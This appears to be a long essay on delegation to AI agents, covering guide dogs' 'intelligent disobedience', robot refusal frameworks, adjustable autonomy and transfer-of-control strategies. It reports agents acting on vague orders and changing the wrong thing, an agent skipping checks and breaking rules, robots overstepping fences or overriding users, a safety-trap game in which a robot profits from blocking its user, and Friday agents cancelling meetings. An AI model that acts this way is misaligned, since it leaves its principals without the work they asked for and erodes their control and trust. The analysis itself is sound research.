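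AI agents have not always been more cautious when the stakes were higher. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five agent configurations vague instructions for maintaining software and servers, such as removing "the old one" when several items fitted. They varied how clear the action and its target were, and whether the damage from a mistake would be contained or would spread to other people and be impossible to undo. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would be contained and in 64.0% when it would not. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 56–68% of cases, depending on the configuration.

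The agents asked a question in between 1.7% and 44.5% of runs. They asked more when the target was unclear, but hardly more when a mistake would be worse. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives an agent something definite to ask about, whereas danger alone does not. Under the value-of-information rule, both should affect whether an agent asks. Some of the models tested were fairly small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may weigh the stakes better.

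### Many copies of one delegate

Ben works for one person, but a thousand people might use the same AI model to book their trains. If the model has a 10% chance of misreading each request and its mistakes are independent, it will misread about a hundred requests. If all the mistakes have a single cause, there is a 10% chance that it will misread all thousand. The total expected loss is 5,000 points in both cases, so the calculation above does not distinguish between them. But losing 50,000 points at once may be much harder to recover from.

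The copies can also interfere with one another by making the same choice. The 8:30 may be a good alternative for one passenger, but if a thousand copies all choose it, most will find it full. A thousand human assistants would probably choose several different trains, if only because some would check their email later than others.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models share mistakes. Trinh and colleagues found that each family of models failed in its own consistent way in both programming and database work. The GPT models tended to act confidently on false beliefs, while Claude often recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Mixing models might help only partly, because Gulati and colleagues found that different models tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Neither study tested how mistakes add up across many copies of a model.

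The case for asking first is stronger when a delegate would make the same mistake with many users, since a thousand users are unlikely to all approve the same bad idea. Such mistakes are also easier to correct, because if the first few users say no, the developer can fix the problem for everyone, provided someone is looking at the answers.

### The value of being predictable

Even if each of Ben's departures improves on what Anna asked for, his habit of departing can leave her worse off if she has to check his work. Suppose he improves on one request in twenty, and each improvement is worth 4 on average, which comes to 0.2 per request. If she now has to open every confirmation to see what he booked, and that inconvenience outweighs the 0.2 gain, she would be better off with an assistant who just did as she said.

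How a delegate reaches a result may also matter to other people who rely on it. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an AI customer-service agent that cancelled two duplicate flights for a passenger. It got full marks on a standard test because it cancelled the right flights. But it never checked that the cancellations had gone through, and it broke a rule against messaging the customer while operating the booking system. Sharma and colleagues argue that such lapses matter for safety, trust and later auditing. The cancellations worked this time, but if the system had failed silently, the agent would have told the passenger that she had a refund coming.

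But predictability doesn't require literal obedience. When Anna's train is cancelled, Ben could always move her to the next one that arrives before noon and text her once he has done it. She could plan around that, and would only have to open the confirmation when she gets a text.

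## Intelligent disobedience

A blind person working with a guide dog decides when to cross a road and tells the dog "forward". If a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. Guide dog schools call this intelligent disobedience. Robotics researchers now use the term for machines that deliberately disobey an instruction in order to protect the person who gave it or that person's aims.

### The dog at the kerb

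The term "intelligent disobedience" comes from The Seeing Eye, which opened in 1929 as the first guide dog school in the United States. Pemberton (2019), in *Cocreating guide dog partnerships*, describes how its methods departed from those of German police and military trainers, who wanted unconditional obedience. The head trainer, Jack Humphrey, taught instructors to give commands in a tone that the dog would take as a request, to be followed if doing so was safe. Instructors spent their first month blindfolded. Later, when the dog led them too close to a pedestrian, they had to walk into the pedestrian so the dog would learn that it was responsible for the route.

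At a crossing, the handler listens to the traffic and gives the command when the cars are moving parallel to the crossing. According to The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs*, the dog then watches for cars that turn right on red or run the light. The dog can refuse to move, but it doesn't choose where to go. If something blocks the pavement, the dog leads the handler up to the obstacle so that she can find out what it is. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* explains that the dog should not generally make a right-angled turn without a command, because the handler would lose her bearings.

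Guide dogs learn to refuse commands only after they have learned to obey them. In an example from Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a trainer says "forward" as a silent electric scooter goes by, then praises the dog for waiting. Handlers then have to maintain the skill. Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023) tells them to wait at a quiet side road until a car is about to pull in front of them, then say "forward" and praise the dog for disobeying.

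A dog can become too cautious or too obedient. Some dogs become so wary that they "stick" at kerbs, and the handler has to stop the exercise for a few days. If a handler habitually rushes her dog across the road, it learns that she wants instant obedience and stops checking for traffic. Pilot Dogs also warns that nobody can guarantee a correct response, because dogs do not know that cars are dangerous.

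Owners still value this behaviour highly. In the interviews reported in *She's a dog at the end of the day*, they praised their dogs' behaviour around traffic more than anything else. One owner said "forward" twice on a main road, and the dog refused both times because a car was about to turn.

### Five steps for a robot

Only about 2% of blind people in the United States work with a guide dog, and each dog costs over $50,000 to breed, train and place. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, proposed building a robot that could do the same work, including the disobedience. In their main example, the handler wants to cross a road and doesn't know that a car is approaching. The robot has stopped, and she urges it on with "hop up", the usual command to a dog that is stalling. They divide what the robot must do into five steps:

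1. Global objectives: the robot has standing aims, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. Local objectives: it works out what she wants now, which is to reach some destination.
3. Plan recognition: it works out how she means to get there, since there may be several crossings nearby.
4. Consistency check: it compares her plan with its objectives and finds that moving forward would endanger her.
5. Mediation: it decides what to do about the conflict. It could wait for the car to pass, or lead her to another crossing.

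A dog can refuse to step in front of a car without knowing where its handler is going, so it can probably manage without the third step. A robot needs that step to foresee trouble further along the route. In Mirsky's example, a handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing she cannot safely use. The robot can propose a different route before they reach that crossing.

She uses this to distinguish intelligent disobedience from command rejection, which concerns only whether to carry out the instruction just given. By that standard, much of what guide dogs do at the kerb is command rejection. Guide-dog schools' older, broader use of "intelligent disobedience" seems more natural, but the distinction is useful because a robot that reasons about the whole route has many more chances to be wrong.

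*Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* describes a 2026 robot that can guide a handler through places it has no map of. A sensor in its handle measures where she is walking. The handler still chooses the direction, while the robot plans the path and avoids obstacles.

### Autonomy and the standing mission

Mirsky argues that an agent's disobedience should suit its level of autonomy. It should also serve what she calls its persistent mission, a goal or set of goals that it keeps across instructions. A guide robot's mission is safe mobility, so it may refuse to cross in front of a car, but it has no business refusing to enter a shop because the handler spends too much there. Her scale has six levels, adapted from those for self-driving cars:

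| Level | What the agent normally does | What disobedience could look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Repeats a fixed routine | None, though a fault may resemble it |
| 1: support | Suggests corrections to a text | Corrects a critical error unasked |
| 2: occasional | Cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles | Refuses to go on cleaning when a small animal is in the way |
| 3: limited | Stitches a wound but hands over to a surgeon if there is a complication | Pauses the surgeon's own stitching when it detects bleeding |
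| 4: full, under constraints | Runs a warehouse inside a fence | Breaks through the fence to remove explosives from a fire |
| 5: full | Manages a farm without supervision | Rejects its mission and grows something else |

A guide dog that refuses to cross a road is at level 2. When it pulls the handler round an obstacle, it is briefly at level 3, because it has taken control of the path.

The scale is more useful for describing disobedience than for deciding when to permit it. At level 1, Mirsky says that the user decides whether to accept a correction, but one of her examples is a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. At level 5, the agent abandons the mission that was supposed to justify its disobedience. The warehouse robot is the most troubling case, because the fence is meant to limit what the robot can do when its judgement is bad.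 If the robot may cross the fence whenever it judges the situation serious enough, the fence protects people only from the robot's minor mistakes.

Mirsky does propose some limits. Researchers should start with fully cooperative settings, in which the agent and the human have the same objectives, and should define clearly where the agent may act on its own. Human designers should keep ultimate control over the thresholds at which the agent intervenes.

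### A game between handler and guide

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the crossing as a game between a leader, who stands for the handler, and a follower, who stands for the guide. In each round the leader proposes an action, which happens if the follower obeys. Otherwise nothing changes and the leader proposes again. The game ends when the leader reaches her goal or comes to harm.

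An action can reach the goal, harm the leader, or do neither. The follower can tell which it will be. The leader recognises actions that reach the goal, but she can't tell a harmful action from one that just moves her somewhere else. The payoffs in each round are:

| Proposed action | Follower obeys | Follower disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Leader 1, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower −1 |
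| Harms the leader | Leader −1, follower −1 | Leader 0, follower 1 |
| Does neither | Leader 0, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower −1 |

In a single round, the follower's best strategy is to refuse harmful actions and obey all others. The leader should propose an action that reaches the goal if there is one. If there isn't, she gets 0 whatever she does, because the follower will block anything harmful.

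Suppose a handler wants to reach a pharmacy. If she turns left at the corner, she will fall into a trench, and if she turns right, she will come to a quiet crossing opposite the pharmacy. Neither turn gets her there in one move, so she can't tell which is safe. She first proposes left, and her guide robot refuses and scores 1. She then proposes right, and it obeys and scores 0. At the crossing, she knows that going forward will take her to the pharmacy, so she proposes that. The robot would lose a point each time it refused, so it obeys, and each of them finishes with 1.

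Suppose there is also a gate at the corner, which leads into a walled courtyard and locks behind them. The only other way out is a broken staircase. The handler can walk around the courtyard safely, but the robot refuses whenever she tries the stairs, so she stays unhurt but never reaches the pharmacy. Hornig and Mirsky call this a safety trap, a set of states in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another state in the set. The robot scores a point each time she tries the stairs, so it can score more in the courtyard than by helping her reach the pharmacy.

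Hornig and Mirsky argue that the leader can prevent this by persistently proposing actions directed at her goal, since the follower loses points by refusing them. They conclude that if the goal is reachable, optimal play gets her there in finite time. This works at the crossing, where she knows which command to repeat, but I doubt that it always works at the corner. Suppose there are trenches both to the left and straight ahead, and she picks one of the three directions at random each time. If the robot refuses only the trenches, it can expect to score 2 points before she picks the safe turn. If it refuses everything, it gains a point each time she proposes a trench and loses one each time she proposes the safe turn, which averages a gain of a third of a point per round. The robot therefore does best by keeping her at the corner for as long as she keeps trying, even if that is forever.

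The problem comes from rewarding the robot for each danger it prevents. If refusing a harmful action scored 0 instead of 1, the robot would gain nothing from the person's bad proposals and would still lose by refusing good ones.

The game also differs from a real crossing in two important ways. Its leader never mistakes a dangerous action for one that reaches the goal, but a handler who says "forward" in front of a car has made this mistake. The game is also static, as Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge, so nothing changes while the follower refuses, whereas real cars drive past. They add that safety traps are especially dangerous if the follower is fallible. If the robot wrongly obeys one harmful command in a hundred, a handler who tries the stairs a hundred times has a 63% chance of falling.

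### What a robot checks before refusing

The follower in the game knows which actions are harmful, but a real robot has to work this out. It might also refuse for reasons other than danger. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions for accepting an instruction. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now, given its other goals. Its social role must oblige it to do the task, and the task must not violate any normative principle.

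They express the last two conditions as a rule:

obl(*α*, *φ*) ∧ ¬per(*α*, ¬*φ*) ⇒ goal(*α*, *φ*)

Robot *α* adopts the goal *φ* if it is obliged to achieve *φ* and is not permitted to leave *φ* undone. An instruction from a supervisor creates the obligation. The robot is permitted to leave *φ* undone if achieving it might harm anyone, including the robot.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated intelligent disobedience with a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected nothing ahead to stand on, so it refused and gave that reason. She repeated the command, and it objected that walking forward was unsafe. She then promised to catch it and gave the command again, and it walked.

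The promise worked because the rule that walking off an edge may cause harm allowed for exceptions. The person did not have to invoke her authority, because she had removed the robot's reason for refusing. But the robot simply believed her, and someone who meant to let it fall could have made the same promise. Briggs and Scheutz present the demonstration as a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how well the method would handle unscripted conversation. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) later argued that the wording of a refusal also matters.

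### Who may overrule a refusal

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine should always give reasons for refusing, and that in at least some cases a person should be able to overrule it. Whether the user may do so depends on the reason:

| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | There is no food in the house for a sandwich | No |
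| Danger to the user | A surgeon wants a medical robot to take a risky approach | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings | An industrial robot could injure workers nearby | No |
| Danger to the machine | Driving off-road would damage a robot taxi | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | A passenger orders an illegal U-turn on an empty street | Yes |
| Inefficiency | Another robot is already due to clean up the spill | In an emergency |

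To overrule a refusal, the user must show that she has the authority and must accept liability for what follows. If the machine objects on ethical or legal grounds, she and the machine must first discuss the objection. Slavkovik and colleagues don't let the user overrule a refusal that protects nearby workers, because the workers haven't consented to the risk.

This reasoning should apply to some of the unethical tasks too. One of their examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails. The recipients have not consented either, and they gain little from the user accepting liability. The distinction between harm to the user and harm to others seems more important here than the one between safety and ethics.

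Slavkovik and colleagues also give two answers on whether a user may overrule a guide robot. When a robot refuses to cross because a driver is running a red light, they say the human should have no choice, since obeying would cause serious harm. But their general rule lets users overrule refusals made for their own safety. One way to reconcile the two is to ask what the user knows. The surgeon understands the risk and accepts it, whereas the handler has not heard the car. Once the robot tells her about it, she is unlikely to insist on crossing.

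### Refusal and the kinds of help

A guide dog that only refuses to cross is not giving critical help, because it neither does what its handler asked nor gets her across the road. Refusal is closer to hyper-critical help, since it puts her safety ahead of her request, although she was presumably thinking of her safety when she listened for traffic. A robot guide gives critical help if it leads her to a safer crossing and they reach the same destination. If it waits for the car to pass and then crosses as she asked, the few seconds' delay is all that separates its help from literal help.

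A delegate can be right to refuse an instruction even when the refusal does not help the delegator. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a nurse robot that ignores a patient's request for water because another patient nearby may be having a cardiac arrest.

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *R-HTN*, compared bare refusal with finding another way. They simulated five drones, each with its own destination, on a grid with ten hazard zones that could move. Obedient drones flew through the zones. A second group stopped when the next move would take them into one and waited for a new command. A third group flew around. On average, 4 to 4.5 of the five drones reached their destinations when they flew around the zones, compared with 2 to 3 when they obeyed and 2 to 2.5 when they stopped. Only the obedient drones entered hazard zones.

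The setup favoured the detour, because there was always a gap between zones and a single step into a zone used 20 of a drone's 38 energy points. The detours were also arguably literal help rather than critical help, because the user expected the shortest path but had specified only the destination.

A companion study, *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026), examined what happens when an agent departs from its task to help other people. A simulated rescue vehicle was assigned one of five victims to save before a deadline, and could pick up others on the way. One version did so whenever this increased its estimate of the overall benefit. Another also checked that it could still save the assigned victim. Both avoided hazard zones. In 1,000 scenarios where hazards did not slow the vehicle, the version with the check completed its assigned rescue 81% of the time, compared with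 51% for the version without it. It also saved more people on average, 1.54 compared with 1.36.

If the person who gave the order wanted to save as many people as possible, the extra rescues by the vehicle that kept its commitment were over-help. The other vehicle sometimes abandoned its assigned victim in order to save more people, but it saved fewer overall. It judged each detour by the immediate gain, so it could pick up someone nearby without counting how the delay would affect the assigned victim. This is a good reason to distrust a departure from instructions when its benefits are easier to see than its harms, though it doesn't show that keeping commitments always saves more people.

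### Does permission to disobey weaken human control?

An obvious objection to intelligent disobedience is that people need to be able to rely on their orders being followed, above all when a machine is making a mistake. Someone who tells a machine to stop wants it to stop even if it has calculated that stopping would be harmful, because the calculation may be wrong. Mirsky adds that people could exploit a capacity to disobey. Users already get language models to ignore safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction, and they could also try to trick a model that may override its instructions for a good enough reason. She suggests a second layer of safeguards to protect the mechanism for disobedience.

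One reply is that the permission to disobey can be very narrow. A handler whose dog won't step in front of a car still decides where to go and when to set out, and has lost only the ability to make one kind of mistake. This is a good defence of letting a delegate refuse to move, but it doesn't cover Mirsky's warehouse robot, which acts outside its limits. Keeping still isn't always safe either, since a guide dog in the middle of a road may need to speed up to avoid a car.

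Another reply, that people can keep the power to overrule the machine, conflicts with Mirsky and Stone's proposal. They want the robot to make the final decision in certain dangerous situations, and even to use reasonable force to stop the handler. If she could overrule it instantly, it couldn't protect her from a car she hadn't heard. But taking that power from her leaves the remaining control mainly with the designers. Mirsky and Stone accept that this makes the designers accountable for the robot's decisions, and that it may conflict with the duty to respect the handler's autonomy.

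With guide dogs, much of the conflict disappears because the handler has agreed to refusals in advance. Pilot Dogs tells handlers to expect a refusal at any time, stay calm and reward the dog. This arrangement is very close to entitlement as Falcone and Castelfranchi define it, although a dog can't share common knowledge in the full sense. Someone who buys a robot without knowing it may refuse her has not agreed to its refusals.

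It is also harder to say what an AI agent may refuse than what a guide dog may. Sharma and colleagues describe a model that does simple arithmetic itself when its instructions require it to use a calculator. The developer may have wanted every calculation to go through the tool, even if skipping it can look like sensible initiative when the answer is right. Sharma and colleagues recommend separating mandatory rules from optional guidance in the agent's instructions. The developer still has to decide in advance which rules should hold even when the agent has a good reason to break them.

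## Adjustable autonomy

How much Ben should decide for himself can change between Friday and Monday. Anna might first name the train, then tell him on Sunday to use his own judgement because the trains are disrupted, and take the decision back once they are running normally. In 1999, Falcone and Castelfranchi defined adjustable autonomy as "dynamically adjusting the level of autonomy of an agent depending on the situation", a definition they took from the call for papers they were answering.

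Both the delegator and the delegate can adjust the delegate's autonomy. Ben changes how much he decides when he books a train other than the one Anna named, or when he rings to say that she had better choose. *Tuning the Collaboration Level with Autonomous Agents* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2001) therefore calls adjustment "bilateral". Adjustment is also bidirectional, since the delegate can end up with more or less to decide, and multidimensional, since the delegate can gain freedom in one respect while losing it in another.

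### The dimensions of autonomy

The most obvious dimension is how open the task is. Falcone and Castelfranchi call delegation closed when the task is fully specified, and open when the delegate chooses the means. In closed delegation, Ben has only executive autonomy, because he just carries out the steps. In open delegation, he also has planning autonomy, because Anna has left him to find and compare trains as well as book one.

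In their 2001 journal article, Falcone and Castelfranchi add three more dimensions: who checks the work, who may restart the negotiation, and how strong the delegation is.

| Dimension | Less autonomy for Ben | More autonomy for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Openness of the task | "Book the 9:00" | "Get me to Milan by noon" |
| Checking | Anna opens every confirmation | Ben checks his own bookings |
| Restarting negotiation | Only Anna may propose new terms | Ben may come back to her with a different plan |
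| Strength of delegation | Ben has promised to book her seat | Anna is counting on a booking that he is making anyway |

Less autonomy on one dimension can force a delegate to use more on another. If Anna tells Ben not to ring her about Milan again, he can no longer reopen the agreement. If the 9:00 train is then cancelled, he must either let the trip fail or pick another train himself, which is a bigger decision than she meant to give him.

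Delegators also have reasons to allow more freedom on one dimension than on another. Anna may trust Ben to find good trains but not to judge what they are worth, so she leaves the route open and limits the price to eighty euros. Falcone and Castelfranchi believe that adjustable autonomy is based on this uneven trust, because a delegator keeps the parts of a task that she doubts the delegate can do and hands over the rest.

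In 2004, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition separated what an agent can do from what it may or must do. They proposed that people can adjust an agent's capabilities, the possibilities open to it, its permissions and its obligations. Falcone and Castelfranchi similarly distinguish self-sufficiency (not depending on the delegator for resources) from freedom to decide, but their dimensions mostly concern freedom to decide. Bradshaw and colleagues' scheme makes it easier to see why some adjustments fail. If Anna tells Ben to book whatever he likes but he has no company card, she has given him permission without the means to use it. Falcone and Castelfranchi's scheme better describes the arrangement between two parties because it includes who checks the work and who may ask for new terms.

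### Help as an adjustment by the delegate

When Ben gives literal help, he uses exactly the discretion Anna gave him. He widens it when he gives over-help, such as adding a taxi, or critical help, such as replacing the 9:00 with the 8:30, because he decides something she did not ask him to decide. He widens it most when he gives hyper-critical help, because he also decides which of her interests to serve. He narrows it when he gives sub-help or hands a decision back to her.

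But a delegate who does less doesn't necessarily decide less. If Ben books Anna only as far as Bologna, he has dropped half the work, though he may have chosen the train freely. If he finds three suitable trains and asks her to pick one, he has done nearly all the work but left the decision to her. The shortlist is the clearer case of reduced autonomy. Sub-help can also be unintentional. In the robot design described in *Redefining User Expectations*, it occurs whenever the robot fails at literal help but still achieves part of the task, so the robot has not adjusted anything.

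Ben can also widen his discretion in one way and narrow it in another. Suppose he moves Anna to a refundable seat on the 8:30 and asks her to confirm it by six. He has taken over the choice of train but given her a check on his work that she had not asked for.

Narrowing Ben's discretion seems safer than widening it, because Anna learns that there is a decision to make, whereas she might discover that he has widened it only when she reads her ticket. Whether Ben may widen it without asking is a question of entitlement. Narrowing can still do harm if it comes late. If Ben hands the choice back ten minutes before the last suitable train leaves, Anna may have no options left.

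### Why either party adjusts

Falcone and Castelfranchi attribute the delegator's adjustments to a "crisis of trust". For example, after Ben books the wrong Monday, Anna goes back to naming the exact train and date. The phrase suggests a loss of trust, but it should also cover the discovery that she has trusted him too little, since a delegator can also give more freedom. After twenty faultless bookings, she might stop opening the confirmations. She may also adjust because her opinion of the circumstances has changed, even if her opinion of Ben has not. She may ask him to ring before he buys anything because the strike has made every timetable doubtful.

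A delegate adjusts its autonomy when it disagrees with how much it has been trusted, whether because of its own abilities or the circumstances. Suppose Anna dictates every connection because she thinks Ben doesn't know the Italian railways. But he lived in Bologna for years, so he trusts his own judgment more than she does and books a better connection. Another time, she tells him to find the best fare, but he doesn't understand the refund rules, so he sends her the options.

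The circumstances may differ from what Anna expected. She may have told Ben to ring before buying because she expected a strike. If the union calls it off, he buys the ticket without ringing. Or she may have left the choice to him because it looked easy. If he then finds that two websites give different arrival times for the same train, he is less confident about the circumstances than she was, so he asks her.

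Ben's confidence in himself is a weaker reason for him to take on more than a change in circumstances is. Anna's low opinion of his knowledge is some evidence that he lacks it, but if he points to the union's announcement, she can check it.

### Levels for AI agents

Engineers have often described autonomy as a single scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment. At level 1, the computer offers no assistance. At level 5, it can suggest an action but carries it out only if the human agrees. In interviews reported in *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, one care worker wanted a robot that would carry out an order, report back and wait for the next, which is close to level 1. Other workers wanted a robot that would think for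 itself but leave the final decision to them.

For agents built on language models, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels, which they named after the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | If Ben were the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand while the user plans | He looks up fares while Anna arranges the trip |
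| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over | He books the trains and she books the hotel |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and expertise | He plans the trip and asks if she minds an early start |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it is stuck or needs approval for a specified risk | He books everything but asks before spending over €100 |
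| 5 | Observer | Makes all the decisions | He books everything, and she can watch |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can choose it separately from the agent's abilities. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every step, while a program that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. They also propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" so that other developers and agents know how an agent behaves. If a user can move an agent from level 3 to level 5 by changing a setting, the certificate would presumably have to cover both levels.

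Other schemes use different levels, and sometimes the same words with different meanings. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has five levels, numbered 0 to 4, which combine four dimensions of authority. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' levels with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead of the user's. On the earlier scale, a "consultant" is an AI that helps when a human calls on it, while on Feng and colleagues' scale it is a human whom the AI consults.

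### How users set the level

In ordinary chats with an AI model, people mostly stay in charge. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from two weeks on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%. The latter share rose to 53.3% for converting documents and 58.7% for making slide decks, where mistakes are easy to spot and correct. Shao and colleagues conclude that who leads depends on both the task and how users word their requests and revise the results.

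A language model sorted the conversations, and the researchers refined its instructions until it agreed with them on ten sample conversations for each attribute. This is a small test, so the percentages may be less exact than they look. The data also exclude Anthropic's agents, such as Claude Code, to which users probably give more freedom.

Anthropic has studied millions of interactions with Claude Code and through its developer interface. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users are more likely to let the agent run without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often. They tend to watch the agent and step in rather than check its actions in advance. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) notes that Claude Code also often limits its own autonomy by asking for clarification,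 which is the kind of narrowing by the delegate that Falcone and Castelfranchi described.

A user can also approve an agent's actions without really checking them. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This alone doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. But Anthropic found that auto mode, which replaces these approvals with automatic checks, did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several subscription plans.

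### What people want to hand over

Surveys can measure preferences that usage data from existing products may not show. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before. Each participant considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

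Of the 2,601 answers, 16.0% were "none", 17.7% "a little", 25.6% "a moderate amount", 25.8% "a lot" and 15.0% "the entire amount". People most wanted to hand over travel and communication, and least wanted to hand over mental health and emotional support, for which 31.8% of answers were "none". They were divided on personal finance, with 18.7% wanting the AI to do none of it and 17.0% wanting it to do everything.

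Participants who wanted at least some help also described how the AI should give it. They wanted it to carry out the task or produce the finished work in 48.0% of the 2,156 usable descriptions, and to assist or work alongside them in 66.2%; 25.6% included both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often delegate the execution of a task but make the final commitment themselves. One participant wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Ben would work this way if he found the train, filled in Anna's details and left her to press "pay".

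However, only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly kept a review, an approval, a veto or the final decision for the human. Some participants may have assumed they would have the final say, because they were asked how the AI should perform the task, not who should approve the result. Others may not have wanted it. The survey shows that some people separate execution from commitment, but not that most do. Its participants were also unusually comfortable with AI (88.2% described themselves as at least moderately knowledgeable about it), and they were judging imagined agents.

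The ratings support a more general distinction between how much of a task an AI does and how closely a person stays involved. After Wheeler and colleagues accounted for trust and other factors, people who thought a task needed more collaboration wanted about as much of it automated as people who thought it needed less.

### What a fixed scale misses

Suppose Anna lets Ben choose any train but pays for it herself. Her colleague Chiara tells her own assistant exactly which train to book and lets him pay without showing her. Ben has more freedom to plan than Chiara's assistant but less freedom to commit. A single scale of autonomy can only rank one above the other or treat them as equal, so it leaves out the difference that matters most if something goes wrong. The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reports that, in recent work, robotics researchers instead ask which functions to give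 the robot, which to leave with the human, and how to change this division as the work proceeds.

Experienced Claude Code users are hard to place for the same reason. They approve fewer steps, which suggests a higher level of autonomy for the agent, but they interrupt more, which suggests a lower one. Someone who approves every request without reading it counts as an approver under the settings, but barely qualifies as an observer in practice.

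A level of autonomy also doesn't show who changed it or why. If Ben now asks Anna before every booking, she may have told him to after a mistake, or he may have started because he found the new website confusing. His level is the same in both cases, but in the first she would need to regain her trust in him before giving him more freedom again, while in the second she could just show him how the website works.

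## Transfer-of-control strategies in agent teams

If Anna doesn't answer Ben's question about a train, the delay mostly affects the two of them. But if five colleagues are waiting in a meeting room to find out whether she is coming, they all lose time until she replies. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied how an agent in Ben's position should decide whom to ask, how long to wait, and what to do if no answer comes. They developed their method after an office system they used themselves went badly wrong.

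### Electric Elves

Electric Elves was a team of software agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each researcher had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings when the user was running late, told the other Fridays about the change, and ordered lunch. When the group needed a presenter for a research meeting, the Fridays held an auction. Each could bid on its user's behalf, stating whether the user was able and willing to present.

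Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether a user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better, but constant questions would have annoyed her, and she might be out of reach.

In the first version, each Friday learned from its user's earlier choices. It recorded a dozen facts about each situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program, C4.5, turned the answers into two sets of branching rules, one for choosing the action and one for deciding whether to ask first.

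When the rules told Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely, while other people arrived at the meeting and sat there with no news. The researchers then gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday acted alone. This helped, but once the system was running around the clock, several things went wrong:

- Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
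- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

Fifty five-minute delays add up to about four hours, though each one is only a small nuisance. Friday was applying a rule it had learned correctly, but it considered only the next five minutes and ignored the effect on everybody else.

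### Why a single choice fails in a team

Earlier methods chose once between asking a human and acting alone, and the choice was final. Some asked when the human's decision had a higher expected value. Others asked when the agent was very uncertain, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when the agent lacked the ability to decide.

In a team, asking and deciding alone can both go badly. If Ben asks Anna and waits for her answer, she may be on a train in a tunnel while five people wait for the meeting to start. If he decides alone, he may tell them to start without her when she is already parking outside. A fixed time limit ends the wait, but Ben then has to decide with no better idea of where she is. The cancelled research meeting was a failure of this kind.

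Some earlier systems could ignore the problem of slow replies because their users answered promptly. Scerri and colleagues discuss one example, LookOut, Eric Horvitz's 1999 program for helping people manage their calendars. It could act, do nothing or open a dialogue, depending mainly on how likely it was that the user wanted help. This is reasonable when the user is at the computer and nobody else is waiting. Scerri and colleagues' model leads to the same choices as LookOut when waiting does no harm, but the best choice can change once waiting becomes harmful.

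### Strategies and their notation

A transfer-of-control strategy is a planned, conditional sequence of actions that either pass the decision to somebody or change the team's arrangements to gain time. The agent works through the sequence until whoever has control makes the decision.

*H* means the human has control, *A* that the agent has it, and *D* that the agent changes the schedule. A number in brackets is the longest time someone keeps control. If there is no number, Scerri and colleagues assume control passes at the best possible moment.

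| Strategy | What Ben does |
|---|---|
| A | Decides at once |
| H | Asks Anna and waits, however long she takes |
| H(5)A | Asks Anna, and decides himself if she hasn't answered within five minutes |
| HDA | Asks Anna, postpones the meeting while he waits, and eventually decides himself |
| ADH | Tries to decide himself, and if he can't do so in time, postpones the meeting and asks Anna |

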